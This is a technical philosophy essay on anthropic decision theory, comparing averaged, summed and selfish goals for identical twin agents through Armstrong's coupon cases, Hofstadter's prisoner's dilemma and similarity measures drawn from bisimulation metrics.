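The orbit average divides by the number of agents that the symmetries exchange. In the incubator, it is unclear whether that number should include people who might have existed but don't. Armstrong's version with Beauty and Snow White, in which each of the two heads worlds has probability 1/4, makes the choice explicit.

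Armstrong distinguishes two kinds of selfish agent. A physically selfish Beauty cares about one particular individual, herself. If only Snow White exists, nothing that happens there matters to her. A psychologically selfish Beauty also ignores Snow White when both exist, but if only one of them exists, she cares about that one, because it has exactly her psychology. If everyone buys the coupon, the values are:

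| Goal | Only Beauty (heads) | Only Snow White (heads) | Both (tails) | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | $-x$ | $-x$ | $2(1-x)$ | £2/3 |
| Average over those who exist | $-x$ | $-x$ | $1-x$ | £1/2 |
| Physically selfish Beauty | $-x$ | $0$ | $1-x$ | £2/3 |
| Psychologically selfish Beauty | $-x$ | $-x$ | $1-x$ | £1/2 |

The physically selfish Beauty's expected value is $\tfrac14(-x)+\tfrac12(1-x)$, exactly half of what the sum gives. Her psychologically selfish counterpart has the same values as the average in every world. (Armstrong's discussion of the Presumptuous Philosopher says that a selfish philosopher would accept only even odds. This fits psychological selfishness. A physically selfish philosopher would bet like one who sums.)

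Now apply the swap. The physically selfish goal isn't invariant, because it gives the two heads worlds different values, $-x$ and 0. Averaging over the swap gives each of them $-x/2$. On tails the swap exchanges two people who each gain $1-x$, so that value stays the same. The expected value of buying is

$$\tfrac14\left(-\tfrac x2\right)+\tfrac14\left(-\tfrac x2\right)+\tfrac12(1-x)=\tfrac12-\tfrac34x,$$

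and the highest price is again £2/3. In each of the three worlds, the new value is half the sum. The divisor is always two, because the group contains both possible people whether or not both exist, and an average with a fixed divisor ranks gambles as a sum does.

The psychologically selfish goal already gives the two heads worlds the same value, so when both people make the same choice, the swap requires no correction and the price stays at £1/2. If only one of them could win something on tails, this goal would also need averaging, and the result would be the average over whoever exists.

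Symmetry alone therefore doesn't settle the price. Both resulting goals are invariant, and both come from applying the same operation to a goal that someone could reasonably call selfish. They differ because the original goals assigned different values to worlds in which the agent is absent. An agent that has always believed it was the only one of its kind may never have had a preference about such worlds.

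Armstrong has argued elsewhere that both versions extend ordinary selfishness, which only ever applied to one person leading one life, and that it is pointless to ask which extension is correct. One reason to favour the psychological version is that few people would treat a friend differently on learning that the friend was a perfect copy of someone who had never existed. An agent can also learn what it cares about by considering whether it would use a teleporter that scans a traveller, builds a copy elsewhere and destroys the original. An agent that would step in cheerfully is probably psychologically selfish, while one that would refuse may be physically selfish. Armstrong also thinks selfishness is unstable, because agents that can change their definition of it will have reasons to do so.

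The physical version has a hidden parameter $C$, the value assigned to the world without Beauty. The table sets $C$ to 0, but any constant would do, and the choice doesn't affect the price of the coupon because buying it doesn't change who exists. $C$ matters once the agent can create or destroy twins. With two possible people, a world that contains one person with welfare $u$ has an orbit average of $(u+C)/2$. Adding the other person with welfare $v$ changes this by $(v-C)/2$. So an extra twin is an improvement only if their welfare is above $C$, which the ordinary sum takes to be zero.

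### Which people the average covers

The price also depends on how many other people the average includes. Armstrong adds $\Omega$ bystanders whom Beauty cares about and whom the coin doesn't affect. Buying then changes the average by $-x/(1+\Omega)$ on heads and by $2(1-x)/(2+\Omega)$ on tails. The two balance at

$$x=\frac{2(1+\Omega)}{4+3\Omega}.$$

With no bystanders the price is 50p. One bystander raises it to about 57p, ten raise it to about 65p, and it approaches £2/3 as the crowd grows, because one extra copy then hardly changes the number of people in the average. So unlike a summing agent, an averaging agent can make a different choice about a coupon depending on whether it includes strangers who have nothing to do with the coupon.

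Pruss (2025), in *Combining epistemic utilities*, finds a similar fault when the thing averaged is the accuracy of people's beliefs. Suppose an agent wants everyone's beliefs to be as accurate as possible on average, and is unsure whether the world contains few people or many. If there are many, its own error barely affects the average. If there are few, its error matters a lot. It can therefore improve the expected average by being more confident that there are few people than its evidence warrants. If there might be infinitely many people, its beliefs about that case make no difference at all. Pruss names summing as the main alternative. (Pruss adds having once had a serious objection to the argument about few and many, and having forgotten it.)

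Exact twins escape part of this, because their beliefs change together. Suppose there is an even chance of one twin or nine, and inaccuracy is the squared error. The credence in "one twin" that minimises the expected penalty is:

| Goal | Only the agent's own credence changes | All the twins' credences change together |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Total accuracy | 0.5 | 0.1 |

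Pruss objects to the 0.9, but twins whose beliefs match are in the right-hand column, where averaging gives the halfer's answer and summing gives the thirder's. The infinite case is also less worrying for these twins, because a change they all make at once still changes the average.

But the fault returns as soon as one twin receives something that the others don't. Armstrong shows this with a version of the Doomsday argument, which infers from our place in history that humanity will probably end soon. Suppose humanity survives and reaches a large population with probability $p$, and an unrelated event has the same probability. One person may choose between a coupon that pays £1 if humanity survives and a coupon that pays £1 if the unrelated event happens. If $p$ is 1/2 and the population is ten with survival and one without, an agent that averages values the survival coupon at 0.05 and the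 unrelated one at 0.275. The agent prefers the unrelated coupon because it divides the pound by the size of the population, although its choice makes it look as if it expects doom. An agent that sums values both coupons equally.

### Armstrong's axioms

Six years before the paper on anthropic decision theory, Armstrong's *Revisiting the anthropic trilemma I* (2011) started from the intuition that a hundred copies who all do the same thing are worth no more than one, so a person about to be copied should want to maximise the copies' average welfare. The copies themselves are selfish once they exist.

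Armstrong tested this on a lottery. The ticket has a one in a million chance of winning. If it wins, a machine makes a trillion copies of the holder, lets them enjoy the news and merges them back into one. After any copying, but before anyone knows the result, everyone who exists is offered the chance to give up one chocolate bar and get two if the ticket has won. Before the draw, the holder dislikes this offer because they will almost certainly lose a bar. After the copying, each copy reasons that a trillion winners, even at a one in a million chance, outweigh a single loser. Each concludes that the ticket has very probably won, and accepts. The holder would therefore pay beforehand to prevent the offer, and someone could exploit that.

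If the holder had wanted to maximise the sum, they would have favoured the offer from the start, because its expected gain was about a million bars and its expected loss about one. The reversal comes from averaging before the draw and being selfish after it. One commenter thought an agent could accept the reversal. A person who expects to be briefly confused might also sensibly pay now to prevent a bad decision later, and nobody could extract unlimited money from them.

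Other comments criticized the average itself. An agent maximizing the average gains by getting rid of its unlucky copies. If one twin has 10 and the other has 2, destroying the poorer one raises the average from 6 to 10, while the sum falls from 12 to 10. The average is also undefined when no copies are left. Armstrong replied that the result then depends on the value of a universe without copies. That is true, but it doesn't remove the incentive to destroy the poorer twin.

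Armstrong's next step was to replace the intuition with four assumptions:

1. The agent attaches no intrinsic value to having some particular number of copies.
2. It has no preference reversals, so it would never pay to change what a later copy will choose.
3. In purely personal matters, such as whether to have chocolate or coffee, all copies choose as the original would have.
4. No copy has a special intrinsic status.

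Armstrong divides the agent's goal into a personal part ("I'd like a chocolate bar") and a shared part, such as wanting everyone in the world to have a healthy meal. Armstrong concludes that, with thirder probabilities, the personal parts are summed, the shared parts are averaged, and all the copies have the same overall utility function.

The shared part of the goal doesn't grow with the number of copies. Suppose there are $n$ copies with probability $p$, and otherwise just one. Someone picks a single copy and promises to do some good in the world if it guesses the number correctly. Thirder reasoning multiplies the odds of the $n$-copy world by $n$, but each copy there has only a $1/n$ chance of getting the offer. These factors cancel, so the copy that gets the offer has credence $p$ in that world. It will then guess as the original would have wanted only if it gives the good deed the same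 weight in both worlds. Each copy therefore has the shared goal at the same strength as the original did, and averaging the copies' identical goals leaves that goal unchanged.

The copies must also care about one another. The original cares about all of them, so it would object if one copy took a very small gain for itself that caused another a larger loss. Since the agent has no preference reversals, that copy must object too, and Armstrong concludes that they all share one utility function.

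Armstrong uses a delayed reward to decide whether the personal parts should be added or averaged. There is one copy now. Ten more will appear in ten minutes and disappear ten minutes after that. The agent can have one chocolate bar now or two in ten minutes, and the extra copies get nothing either way. An agent that averages divides the two later bars among eleven copies, values them at about 0.18, and takes the single bar now. Without the extra copies, it would have waited. By the third assumption, their presence shouldn't matter, so each copy's personal utility must keep its full weight, and the total is a sum.

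Summing causes trouble when the copies get chocolate too. If each of the eleven gets two bars in ten minutes, the sum is 22, which exceeds the three bars that the one remaining copy could have after twenty minutes. Without the copies, the agent would have preferred the three bars. The problem is worse if the agent can choose between two bars and one bar plus a million copies who each eat a bar and then merge back into the agent. The sum for the second option is 1,000,001. The commenter who raised this example would take the two bars, as most people probably would, and thought that any theory that recommends giving up a bar for such brief duplicates should be rejected.

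Armstrong's general reply to counterexamples was that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, so anyone who dislikes it should reject an assumption. The obvious candidate is the third, which says that an offer to one copy is worth the same however many other copies exist. An agent that averages denies this. The first assumption also seems to conflict with the result, since a summing agent with a pleasant life always wants more copies. Armstrong explained that this assumption was meant only to exclude lucky and unlucky numbers, and might not be necessary.

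The commenter proposed some repairs. The agent could sum when a decision affects one copy and average when it affects all of them. But then eleven bars would be worth 11 if given separately and 1 if given together. The agent could instead divide the sum by the number of copies that will ever exist. This would solve the problem of the delay if that number were fixed. But if the agent controls the number, it could raise the average by creating unhappy copies, as long as the existing ones were even unhappier. If one copy has a welfare of $-5$, adding another at $-1$ raises the average to $-3$. Finally, the agent could use the sum only for choices that don't affect how many copies there are. That limits the damage but leaves the agent without a goal for the choice about the million copies.

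### Whether extra copies count

The million copies seem worthless because they add no new experience. Wei Dai considers such copies in *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*. They run the same deterministic program on the same inputs, so they never influence one another or diverge. In his thought experiment, a powerful being tells you that you live in a simulation of which there are 100 such copies. The organisation that runs them is short of money. It can either shut down 99 copies and keep one for certain, or gamble on a 1 per cent chance of keeping all 100, with a 99 per cent chance of losing them all.

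The expected number of surviving copies is one in both cases, so an agent that sums is indifferent, while an agent that averages strongly prefers to keep one copy. If each surviving copy's future is worth 1 and an empty world is worth 0, the averaging agent values the certain option at 1 and the gamble at 0.01. Wei Dai also prefers the certain option and expects most people would too, because extra identical copies don't seem to add much as long as one lives on. Ordinary caution about risk doesn't explain the preference. As a commenter points out, people avoid gambles with money because the first hundred pounds are worth more to them than the last hundred, so being cautious about copies already assumes that extra copies are worth less.

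Another commenter adds 50 copies that someone else will keep running whatever happens. Indifference between the two options then looks more reasonable, and averaging does rank them equally. But averaging gives the same rank to shutting down all 100 original copies and spending the money on a party, since the remaining 50 do just as well. The commenter still thinks this third option is worse than the other two, and summing also ranks it lower.

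The case for averaging is strongest when the number of copies changes and no copy can notice. Ninety-nine copies can vanish, or a hundred can become two hundred, and every remaining mind has the same thoughts as before. A commenter on Wei Dai's post concludes that doubling the copies can't add pleasure, because the mind can't detect the change. A selfish agent has a further reason to favor averaging. If someone offers to double its copies from one to two and reduce each one's welfare from 1 to 0.6, an agent that maximizes the sum accepts because the total rises to 1.2, even though each copy will experience only a worse life.

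This gives only limited support for averaging. A death on the other side of the planet may also make no difference to your experience, but it still matters. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that if a second copy of a brain adds no experience, there seems to be no moral objection to copying a brain in agony. He finds this hard to accept and concludes, in *Quantity of experience*, that two brains in identical states have two experiences. Two experiences could still be less than twice as valuable as one, and Wei Dai asks in the comments whether this explains the preference for keeping one copy for certain. That answer seems weak for agony and more plausible for chocolate, though it is hard to say why the two should differ.

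Bostrom argues that if a computer runs a mind on unreliable components, or with varying degrees of parallelism, there can be a fractional number of identical experiences. *The ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds* sets out a more radical view, on which the number of physical copies of an experience isn't well defined and therefore can't matter.

An agent that averages has this problem too, because it needs to know how many copies there are unless they all fare alike. Suppose A runs on one computer and B runs on two that stay perfectly in step, and only B gets a prize, worth 1. If B's two computers count as one person, the sum is 1 and the average is 1/2. If they count as two people, the sum is 2 and the average is 2/3.

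## Checking whether the averaged goal changes what the agent does

Replacing "my welfare" with the average welfare of all the twins doesn't always change what the agent does. In the two rooms with buttons, an occupant presses whether it wants only its own prize or wants both occupants to have prizes. The replacement can change the agent's choice only if that choice affects another twin's welfare. Even then, it makes no difference when the agent is choosing one policy for all the twins, including itself.

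### Why the two goals rank shared policies alike

Suppose that $n$ twins all follow the same policy $\pi$, and that the agent thinks it equally likely to be any of them. The policy may tell them to randomise, in which case each twin rolls its own die. Write $P(w\mid\pi)$ for the probability of world $w$ when everyone follows $\pi$, and $u_i(w)$ for twin $i$'s welfare in that world. A selfish agent works out the expected welfare of each twin it might be, and weights each result by $1/n$:

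$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac1n\sum_w P(w\mid\pi)\,u_i(w)=\sum_w P(w\mid\pi)\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i(w).$$

The right-hand side is the expected orbit average. Both sides contain the same terms, added in a different order. So if a selfish agent prefers one shared policy to another, an averaging agent prefers it by the same margin. An observer could not tell which of the two goals the twins had by watching them choose among shared policies.

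In an exactly symmetric model, twins who share a policy have the same expected welfare, so the agent doesn't even need equal credences. Armstrong similarly says that identical agents with identical strategies can't gain, in expectation, at each other's expense.

The equivalence depends on these assumptions:

- The options are shared policies. The agent compares "we all do this" with "we all do that", and never considers "I do this while my twin does that".
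- The number of twins is fixed, and the agent has the same chance of being each of them in every world. If the number varies, some selfish agents will pay more for a coupon than averaging agents will.
- Both agents maximise expected utility.
- The agent keeps to its policy. An agent that learns which twin it is, or that gets an offer no other twin gets, may have a reason to reconsider.

The first assumption is the controversial one, and the prisoner's dilemma shows how much depends on it.

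### A prisoner's dilemma between twins

A and B sit in separate rooms, and each decides whether to cooperate or defect without hearing from the other. The payoffs, in dollars, are those that the AI researcher Douglas Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, offered to a group of friends:

| A's choice | B's choice | A gets | B gets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 |
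| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If A is selfish and treats B's choice as fixed, A defects, because defecting gives A 5 instead of 3 if B cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. Defecting dominates, meaning it is better whatever the other player does. B reasons the same way, so each gets 1.

With the averaged goal, cooperating dominates because it raises the average from 2.5 to 3 if B cooperates and from 1 to 2.5 if B defects. By cooperating, A lowers its own payoff by 2 in the first case and 1 in the second, but raises B's by 3 and 4. So an averaging agent cooperates even if it ignores or doesn't know about the link between its decision and B's.

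A selfish agent that does use the link expects B to choose as it does, so it compares only two outcomes, 3 each and 1 each, and cooperates. The only twin that defects is one that is selfish and ignores linked decisions.

Randomising doesn't help here. If both twins cooperate with probability $p$, each expects

$$3p^2+5p(1-p)+(1-p)^2=1+3p-p^2,$$

which Hofstadter points out is highest at $p=1$. Replacing A's payoffs with the averages gives the same formula, because the single term $5p(1-p)$ becomes two terms of $2.5p(1-p)$.

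### When the best outcome is a split

If the top payoff rises from 5 to 10, a lone defector gets 10 and a lone cooperator still gets 0, so a split averages 5, which is better than the 3 from joint cooperation. The averaging twins would then prefer that one cooperate and the other defect. But if they are deterministic and identical, they can't do this, since any reason for A to defect is equally a reason for B to defect.

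They can do better than 3 if each has its own source of randomness. When both cooperate with probability $p$, the expected average is

$$3p^2+10p(1-p)+(1-p)^2=1+8p-6p^2.$$

This is highest at $p=2/3$, where it is about 3.67. The twins then both cooperate with probability 4/9, split with probability 4/9 and both defect with probability 1/9. Selfish twins choosing a shared policy have the same formula for their own expected payoff, so they also choose 2/3. (The dice have to be independent. If both twins use random number generators that start from the same seed, their choices always match, and the best they can do is cooperate for 3.)

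Some invariant goals lead to different behaviour from the selfish one here. An agent that judges a world by its worst-off twin counts a split as 0 and always cooperates, while one that judges by the best-off twin counts a split as 10 and cooperates with probability 9/16. So we can't tell a selfish twin from an averaging one by its behaviour, but we can tell either from a twin with one of these other goals.

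The averaged goal is less helpful in this game to an agent that ignores linked decisions. Such an agent wants to do the opposite of what its twin does, so if it expects its twin to cooperate, it defects. The twin has the same expectation and also defects, so the average falls to 1, the lowest possible value.

*For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) proves a theorem that offers some reassurance. It covers games in which all the players receive the same payoff, as twins with the averaged goal do. If the players follow the best policy they can all share, none of them can improve the result by changing its own choice alone. If one player could, then all of them could shift a little probability towards the better action. A small enough shift would rarely change more than one player's action at once, so the group would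 gain, and the original policy couldn't have been the best.

This holds for the twins. If B cooperates with probability 2/3, the expected average is 11/3 whether A cooperates or defects. A selfish A that took B's probability as fixed would prefer to defect, because its expected payoff would be 7 from defecting and only 2 from cooperating.

Emmons and colleagues also show why this reassurance is limited. In one of their examples, two identical self-driving taxis have to serve two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. The best shared policy is for each taxi to choose by tossing a fair coin, but if one taxi starts to favour the home trip even slightly, the other should always take the work trip. Similarly, if twin A believes that B cooperates with a probability just above 2/3, A's best reply is to defect for certain. The theorem shows that averaging twins have no reason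 to leave the best shared policy once both follow it, but it doesn't explain how twins who reason separately would arrive there.

### Superrationality

Hofstadter wanted to show that selfish players should cooperate without any change to their goals. In 1983 he wrote to twenty friends and asked each to make a single choice, to cooperate or defect, which he would play against each of the other nineteen. Each would get \$57 if everyone cooperated and \$19 if everyone defected. He told them to get as much money as possible for themselves, and explicitly not to try to maximise the total paid out. If he had asked them to maximise the total, cooperating would have dominated, as it does for twins with the averaged goal.

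His argument starts from the claim that a valid argument convinces every rational thinker. If there is a correct answer to the dilemma, all rational players will find it, just as two schoolchildren in different counties get the same result when they divide 507 by 13. So either everyone cooperates or everyone defects. Since \$57 is more than \$19, a rational player cooperates. Hofstadter calls players superrational if they reason this way and rely on the others to do so too.

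Fourteen of the friends defected and six cooperated, so each defector got \$43 and each cooperator got \$15. Some of the cooperators hadn't used Hofstadter's argument. One tossed a coin, and another didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector. The result is awkward for Hofstadter because either rational people don't all reach the same answer, or most of the clever people he chose weren't rational in his sense. In both cases, a player would have been unwise to count on the others.

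Exact twins avoid this problem because they must choose alike, or at least with the same probabilities, however rational they are. But knowing this doesn't give them a reason to cooperate, since they would also choose alike if both defected. To have such a reason, a twin has to compare its options as if it were choosing for both.

Some language models seem not to take that step. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), models learned how similar the other player's reasoning was to their own, then played a dilemma. At 80 per cent similarity, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 defected in one case after reasoning that both players would see that defecting dominates. In another, it calculated that cooperating was worth 1.6 and defecting 1.4, and it cooperated. It also defected in a case with 100 per cent similarity, predicting that a player who reasoned identically would defect too, which was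 correct given its own reasoning.

### The causal objection

Sidney Nagel, one of the friends who defected, told Hofstadter that his choice couldn't affect anyone else's, so he might as well treat theirs as fixed. Causal decision theorists reason the same way, judging an act by what it causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* calls cooperating with a twin "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it is good evidence that the twin cooperates but doesn't cause the twin to do so.

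*Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis 1979) argues that each prisoner faces a version of Newcomb's problem. In that problem, someone can take an opaque box alone or take it together with a transparent box that holds \$1,000. A predictor has already put \$1 million in the opaque box if it expected the person to leave the transparent one. In Lewis's version of the dilemma, each prisoner can take or leave \$1,000, and gets \$1 million if and only if the other prisoner leaves their \$1,000. A prisoner's own choice doesn't affect whether they get the million, so a causal decision theorist takes the thousand.

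Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, defends the causal answer with an example of two embezzlers, each of whom can pay the other \$1 million or keep \$1,000. If people from one population meet at random, the cooperators among them end up \$1,000 worse off on average than the defectors. This is a good reply to Hofstadter's hope that people would cooperate because they are broadly alike. It doesn't apply to exact twins, since a twin who cooperates always meets a cooperator. Neal also considers a case closer to theirs, in which people meet only members of their own group and some groups cooperate more than others. Cooperators may then do better on average, but Neal would still defect, because nobody controls which group they are in.

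Neal suspects that people who find this uncomfortable morally object to the embezzlers' total selfishness. If so, they have partly adopted the averaged goal without noticing. That may explain some people's intuitions, but Hofstadter's argument doesn't require any concern for the other player.

Leslie (1991) thinks the causal theorist asks for too much. Suppose the other half of the universe contains my exact double, who is bound to do whatever I do. If I want a bird killed over there, I only have to throw a stone at the matching bird here. Leslie calls this "quasi-causing" the other throw. He accepts that it isn't real causation but argues that it is just as good for getting things done.

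*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes an embedded agent that could reason like this without a special rule about twins. The agent has beliefs about whole universes that include itself. If a universe contains a copy running the same policy, the agent's own action is evidence about what the copy does. Some other designs separate an agent's beliefs about its own policy from its beliefs about its environment, so its actions give it no evidence about the world.

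With exact twins, the argument that defecting dominates relies on 5 being more than 3 and 1 being more than 0, but the outcomes worth 5 and 0 can't occur if deterministic twins always choose alike. A causal theorist can reply that all deliberation is like this, since a deterministic agent will take only one of its options but still has to imagine taking the others. The disagreement is then about what the agent should hold fixed while imagining them. Under causal theory it holds fixed everything its choice doesn't cause, including the twin's action, while under linked reasoning it holds fixed the fact that both agents run the same program.

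Linked reasoning seems the better choice for exact twins, because the model they are using includes the fact that they are exact twins, and the causal calculation has to imagine that this fact fails. The case is weaker for two people who merely think in similar ways. Armstrong adds that even causal agents would want other agents, including their own future copies, to use such links. A selfish agent could therefore see linked reasoning as a deal good for everyone who follows it, though a causal agent would still ask why it should keep its side.

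Not knowing which twin it is doesn't lead a selfish causal agent to cooperate. Whether it is A or B, it expects to gain by defecting. Neal's treatment of Newcomb's problem shows what has to be added. Suppose the predictor works by simulating the person, who can't tell whether she is the original or the simulation. If she is the simulation, her choice really does cause the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. Neal assumes that even the simulation wants the original to get the money, and averages the payoffs over the two people she might be:

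| Her choice | The other takes one box | The other takes both |
|---|---|---|
| One box | \$1,000,000 | \$500,500 |
| Both boxes | \$500,500 | \$1,000 |

Taking one box now dominates, so causal theory recommends it. The same four numbers are the twins' average payoffs in Lewis's dilemma, so the averaged goal makes cooperating dominate there too. If the simulation doesn't care what happens to the original, its choice makes no difference to anything it wants. The person should then decide as if she were the original, which under causal theory means taking both boxes.

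Neal doubts that such indifference is coherent, because a person changes from minute to minute, and someone who cared only about "me" in a strict sense wouldn't care about her own future either. That doesn't seem to follow, because a selfish person can care about whoever her present life leads to, and the simulation's life doesn't lead to the original's.

### Whether the averaged goal is still needed

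Twins who already choose shared policies don't need the averaged goal to guide their actions, because they would behave in exactly the same way if each kept the goal "my welfare". Their cooperation is therefore no evidence that they have stopped being selfish. The averaged goal may still be convenient for a programmer who has to write down one function of uncentred worlds, since it ranks shared policies the same way without mentioning "me".

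When twins ignore the link between their decisions, the averaged goal raises their payoff from 1 to 3 in the first dilemma. In the second, it gives them a reason to stay with the best shared policy but doesn't give them a way to find it.

Another of Hofstadter's puzzles, the Platonia dilemma, shows that the averaged goal can also remove a temptation. Twenty people can each send a telegram, and if exactly one person does, that person wins a billion dollars. If everyone sends with probability $p$, the chance that somebody wins is highest at $p = 1/20$, where it is about 38 per cent. Suppose you use a twenty-sided die to decide, and you roll a number that means you shouldn't send. You can't win if you follow the roll, but if you send anyway, you have about a 38 per cent chance of winning, because that is the chance that none of the other nineteen send. Hofstadter answers that someone who would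 ignore a bad roll never really decided to follow the die. He suggests that anyone who doubts their willpower should imagine a button that rolls the die and irrevocably acts on the result.

An averaging player doesn't need the button. After a bad roll, sending a telegram produces a winner if none of the other nineteen players send one, which has probability $(19/20)^{19}$. Staying silent produces a winner if exactly one of them sends one, which has probability $19\cdot\tfrac1{20}\cdot(19/20)^{18}$. These probabilities are equal, so on average the player neither gains nor loses by overruling the die.

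## When the symmetry is approximate or breaks

If someone scratches the wall of B's room, each occupant can then tell which one it is, as with the green and red walls, so the swap is no longer a symmetry. If an agent averages only over exact twins, A's goal goes straight from the average of both occupants' welfare to A's welfare alone. A would have given up £1 to get B £1.01 before the scratch, but afterwards wouldn't give up a penny to get B a million pounds.

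An agent that learned its model from experience would almost never have a twin under this rule. Suppose both buttons deliver a prize with true probability 0.9, but the agent's estimates, from a few thousand trials each, are 0.897 and 0.904. These estimates don't satisfy the equations for a symmetry, so whether the agent cares about the other occupant depends on how many decimal places it keeps. Neither occupant can tell which button it has. The rule stops the agent from averaging but doesn't specify whose welfare it should pursue instead.

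### Why the jump matters

The jump is hard to reconcile with de Blanc's requirement that the translation between nearly isomorphic models be nearly an isomorphism. The scratched and unscratched models are nearly isomorphic, with A matching A and B matching B, and an averaged goal translated by that matching is still an average. So an agent that discovers its twin on Monday and the scratch on Tuesday keeps averaging, while an agent that discovers both on Tuesday stays selfish. The two agents end up with different goals even though they started with the same goal and ended with the same model.

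Because of the jump, a tiny error in the new model could lose the agent nearly everything it wanted, since "A's welfare" and "B's welfare" can fit the old model almost equally well and still recommend opposite actions. Someone could defend the jump by comparing the scratch to an extra penny that breaks a tie between two bids on a house, since the scratch gives the agent a reason to identify itself with A where it had none before. But the stakes are different, because a seller who misjudges bids a penny apart loses only a penny.

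Computer scientists have a similar problem with bisimulation, which counts two states of a system as equivalent if they look alike and lead to equivalent states with the same probabilities. *Distribution-based Bisimulation and Bisimulation Metric in Probabilistic Automata* (2015) notes that even a tiny change in the probabilities destroys the equivalence, and *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (2012) notes that slight numerical differences can produce vastly different groupings of the states. The usual remedy is to replace the yes-or-no test with a distance that is zero for equivalent states and small for similar ones.

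### Weighting the twin by similarity

A selfish agent could do the same with its concern for its twin. Let $s$ measure how similar the other occupant is, from 0 for a complete stranger to 1 for an exact twin, and let

$$U=\frac{u_{\text{me}}+s\,u_{\text{twin}}}{1+s}.$$

At $s=1$ this is the orbit average, and at $s=0$ it is plain selfishness. If the scratch lowers $s$ to 0.99, the agent's own weight rises from 0.5 to about 0.503. The agent will then give up £1 if the other occupant gains more than £$1/s$, or about £1.01.

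The formula removes the jump, but the symmetry argument doesn't support it. That argument assumes that nothing in the model favours one twin over the other. A scratch that both can see breaks this assumption, and it is hard to see why the argument should still keep 99 per cent of its force. The formula also refers to "me" again, so A and B have different goals for any $s$ below 1 and agree only in the limit. An agent that uses the formula has therefore already accepted one utility function per occupant, and needs some other reason to care about the twin.

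One possible reason comes from de Blanc's method. The agent could keep both maps to the old model, one identifying it with A and the other with B, and weight them by how well they fit. If B's map scores worse by $\Delta$, let $s=e^{-\Delta/T}$, where $T$ sets how quickly a poor fit loses weight. This gives the similarity formula and a meaning for $s$, but nothing in either model determines $T$. A scratch makes the agent almost entirely selfish if $T$ is very small, and hardly changes its goal if $T$ is very large. Kullback–Leibler divergences can also be infinite. If B sees something that the old model ruled out completely, $s$ drops straight to zero and the jump returns.

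A reply to *Where do selfish values come from?* sketches a psychological source for graded concern. In this account, infants first form the concept of a person, then learn to care about themselves and others at different rates, depending on how strongly they catch other people's emotions. Most people catch these emotions only partially, so they end up somewhat selfish. This may be roughly how humans work, but it makes concern depend on contact, so a person could care more about a stranger crying in the same room than about an exact twin in a room they will never enter.

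Even if $s$ is agreed, the formula is still a choice. Replacing $s$ with $s^2$ gives the same results for exact twins and complete strangers, but different results for everyone else. The natural extension to many people adds $s_i u_i$ to the agent's own utility for each of them and divides the total by $1+\sum_i s_i$. If each of eight billion people has a similarity of only 0.001, their combined weight is eight million times the agent's own. A formula meant to make selfishness fade in gradually then makes the agent almost selfless. The agent could avoid this by ignoring everyone below some level of similarity, but then a tiny difference in similarity could decide whether a person counts at all.

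A cut-off causes a further problem, because similarity doesn't divide people into groups as symmetries do. If one symmetry takes A to B and another takes B to C, performing both takes A to C. *Perturbation equivalence in labelled Markov chains* (2026) studies a looser relation, which holds between two states if some adjustment of the probabilities would make them equivalent. In one example, the relation holds between states $s$ and $v$ and between $t$ and $v$, but not between $s$ and $t$. If three occupants A, B and C were related like this, with B in the place of $v$, A would average over A and B, C over B and C, and B over all three, so A and B would have different goals even though they counted each other as twins.

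### Measuring similarity

The work on bisimulation might supply a measure of similarity. Its most widely studied distance between two states is the probability that processes started from them eventually show a visible difference when their random steps are matched as closely as possible. An agent could set $s$ to 1 minus this distance.

But this distance can jump too. *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two states are 0.05 apart, and any change of a certain kind, however small, moves them to a distance of 1. The two rooms show how this can happen. Suppose A's wall stays clean for ever, while B's wall has a one in a million chance of getting a scratch each day. Given unlimited time, B's wall is certain to get one, so the distance is 1 and $s$ is 0. If the daily chance is exactly zero, the distance is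 0 and $s$ is 1. The agent's concern for B therefore jumps as it did before, even though neither wall has a scratch yet.

Exact twins are especially exposed to this. Fatmi and colleagues prove that the distance between two equivalent states stays small under all small changes only if the two processes can be matched so that they are certain to end up in the same state. Two occupants whose rooms stay separate forever never reach the same state, so they fail this condition. Fatmi and colleagues also warn that merging equivalent states can be dangerous when their probabilities are only estimates, and they give a fast algorithm for checking whether a given distance is liable to jump.

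The agent can smooth the distance by giving later differences less weight. If each day's delay reduces a difference's weight by 1 per cent, the wall that might get a scratch is only about 0.0001 away from the clean one. The agent's concern for its twin then depends on a discount rate that the agent has to choose, because the symmetry doesn't determine it.

All these distances compare what happens to the two occupants, which may not be what should matter. The occupant of a perfect copy of A's room could have entirely different memories, and someone with all of A's memories could be in a room that looks nothing like A's. Armstrong has suggested that a selfish agent might give almost identical copies partial credit "along some scale", and the choice of scale would then be part of the agent's values.

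### Mixing the averaged goal with the original

Engineers who train robots often face tasks that are symmetric in most places but not everywhere. Turning a whole scene by 90 degrees may leave one robot's planned move as good as before and send another robot into an obstacle. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments*, build a symmetric version of such a task by averaging its rewards and transition probabilities over the group. They then mix the two versions, giving the original weight $\lambda$ and the average weight $1-\lambda$. For two twins, the mixed reward is exactly the similarity formula with

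$$\lambda=\frac{1-s}{1+s}.$$

In their method, $\lambda$ varies from one situation to another. They train one predictor that has to respect the symmetry and another that doesn't. Where the two disagree unusually strongly, they use the original task, and elsewhere they use the averaged one. Training was more stable with $\lambda$ set to 0 or 1 than with intermediate values. This approach works because the robot has a real task, and averaging is a shortcut that may or may not fit it, but an agent translating a selfish goal has no finished goal on the new model to compare the average with.

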